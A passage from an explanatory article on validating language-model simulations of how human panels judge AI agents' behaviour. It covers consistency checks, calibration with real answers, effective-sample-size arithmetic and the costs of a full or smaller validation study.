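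The study also hasn't shown that the simulations are useless on new families. The interval reaches 6 points, so the real gain could be above the pass mark. Recruiting more people would hardly narrow the interval. With 150 reserved families of two cases each, instead of 50, the standard error would be 1.5 points, even if each member still judged only 20 reserved cases.

The secondary baseline shows why the team had to choose the main one in advance. Suppose the language model, given no information from the panel, correctly predicts 66% of the members' answers on the reserved families. The simulations beat it by 5 points and would just have passed if the standard error were similar, so a team free to pick its baseline afterwards could have announced a success. But the language model might be too tolerant of AI agents, and the 6,400 human judgments would make its predictions stricter for every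 member. This would raise its accuracy without helping it predict how Ana's answers differ from Ben's.

The pass for new people also needs an expiry date. The gain was 7 points and the pass mark is 5, so the developer should stop relying on the simulations if the anchor cases suggest that changes of opinion have reduced the gain by more than 2 points.

### Checks before paying for human answers

A team can find out that a simulation is poor before recruiting anyone. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two checks that need few or no human answers. They asked nine language models to rate how much various claims would harm particular groups if the claims spread. Such ratings could help fact-checkers decide which claims to look at first. The models answered as men, as women and as an average person.

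One check is whether the answers are consistent with each other. If men rate a claim at 2 and women rate it at 4, the average person can't rate it at 5. Neumann and colleagues tried 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, and the average person's rating fell between the two groups' ratings on at least 80% of claims in only 12 of them. The other check is whether the groups differ where an informed person would expect them to. Men and women should agree about "A circle is round" but differ over claims about abortion. None of the models got both of these right.

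The consistency check may wrongly fail some models. If a model gives men, women and the average person the same range of answers, chance determines which of the three sample averages lands in the middle. The average person's will be there only about a third of the time (ignoring ties), so the model would fail even though its answers are consistent. This could affect most of the newer models, which showed too little difference between men and women on divisive topics.

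Both checks are easy to adapt. The team can ask the model what share of the panel would accept a given case, then compare its answer with the share who accept it in its 400 individual predictions. It can also add a few cases with obvious answers, such as an assistant that gives the correct time when asked, and check that simulated people of every age and party approve. In the 2025 version of the paper, Neumann and colleagues also tested whether answers stay the same when the model's maker updates it. One update to GPT-3.5 moved simulated men's ratings of abortion claims by 1.25 points and simulated women's by only 0.11, so the team should use the same model version throughout the study.

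Neumann and colleagues say that passing shows only that an approach is basically viable. Their checks also apply to groups rather than individuals. A little training can improve one result while harming the other. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims, it passed every test of expected differences, but its score on the consistency check dropped from 44% to 19%. The checks are useful for rejecting bad simulations early, but they can't replace any of the four results in the table.

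### Whether a pass would be enough

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using simulations. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human answers agree in some situations, then rely on simulated answers alone in others. In statistical calibration, researchers keep collecting some human answers in the situation they are studying and use them to correct the simulated ones. Hullman and colleagues consider heuristic validation, even with a pass mark, good enough for exploring ideas but not for drawing firm conclusions.

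Their main reason is that a small average error can still distort a result. They cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labeled 90% of items correctly. When the researchers used those labels in a regression, the estimate was off by about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happens when the errors are related to what the researchers are studying. If a simulation makes older people's judgments too lenient and younger people's too strict, its overall accuracy may look fine while its comparison of the two groups is badly wrong.

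The worked study does meet one of their conditions, because it tests the simulations on a random sample from a defined set of cases. The team drew its reserved families from a list of 100, so a pass would have been good evidence about the kinds of cases on that list. But next year's agents may do things that nobody thought to list. No test the team can run today would cover those, which is a strong reason to keep asking real people.

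Calibration works like this in the simplest case. Suppose that the developer has 1,000 new cases, and the simulated panel accepts the agent's behavior 64% of the time on average. The team picks 100 of the cases at random and puts them to the real panel, which accepts 55%. On the same 100 cases, the simulated panel accepted 63%, so it was too lenient by 8 points. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 cases is

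64% − (63% − 55%) = 56%.

This works on average however bad the simulations are, because the real answers reveal the bias. Bad simulations just make the estimate less precise.

So far, the savings have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones in moral dilemmas, the result was as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been. For the average answer to a single case, the potential saving depends on the correlation *r* between predicted and actual answers across people. With unlimited simulated answers and the best possible weighting,

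effective number of people = actual number / (1 − *r*²).

The Columbia twins' average correlation was 0.20, which would make a sample of 100 real people as informative as one of 104. The twins would help more with an average over many cases. Their correlation across items was 0.77, which by the same formula would make 100 cases as informative as about 250. The gain would be smaller for AI-conduct cases that people find about equally acceptable.

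Neumann's and Hullman's groups disagree about what to do with a simulation that contradicts itself. Neumann and colleagues say that users should change their approach or even abandon it, rather than note the problem and carry on. With calibration, a developer could safely use the same simulation, because the method doesn't assume that the predictions are accurate or even consistent. The better advice depends on the purpose. Calibration corrects an average over cases or people, so it suits a developer who wants to know how the panel as a whole would react. It doesn't improve the prediction for Ben, so a developer who wants to know who would object still needs simulations that pass an individual test on new families.

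### Costs and a smaller study

At $15 an hour and about a minute per case, the study's main costs would be:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| 500 people for an hour each | $7,500 |
| Writing and checking 200 cases | $5,000 |
| Retest of 100 people | $500 |
| Anchor cases after a year | $1,000 |
| Total | $14,000 |

This leaves out recruitment fees and the team's analysis time. At these prices, $1,500 buys either another 100 panel members or another 30 reserved families of two cases. The extra members would leave the standard error for reserved families at 2.5 points, while the extra families would reduce it to 2.0.

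A small team can take advantage of this. Suppose that it recruits only 100 panel members, writes 40 training cases, and reserves 80 families with a single case in each. Every member judges 20 training cases and 20 reserved ones. The standard error for the reserved families is

√(0.04 / 80 + 0.20 / 2,000) = 2.4 points,

about the same as in the full study, for $4,500. The team gives up the test on new people, which it doesn't need if it will only ever simulate its own panel. It can retest 30 people instead of 100 and leave the anchor cases until it knows whether the simulations will still be in use a year later. The most common answer to each reserved case would rest on only about 25 judgments, so the baseline would sometimes pick the wrong side of a close case and make the simulations look slightly better. And 100 people are too few to say much about smaller groups.

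If the team needs to save money, it should still keep the steps that cost almost nothing. It can reserve whole families and set a pass mark without paying anyone, and registering predictions takes only a file with a public date. It can also shuffle the predictions among panel members, as Ahn and colleagues did, to check that they are specific to each person.

Hullman and colleagues suggest asking whether the human answers needed to correct a simulation would have been enough by themselves. Here, having 100 real people judge a new case costs $25, so the $14,000 for the full study would pay for 560 cases. A developer who expects fewer than 560 new cases before the simulations go out of date would do better to skip the study and ask the panel.
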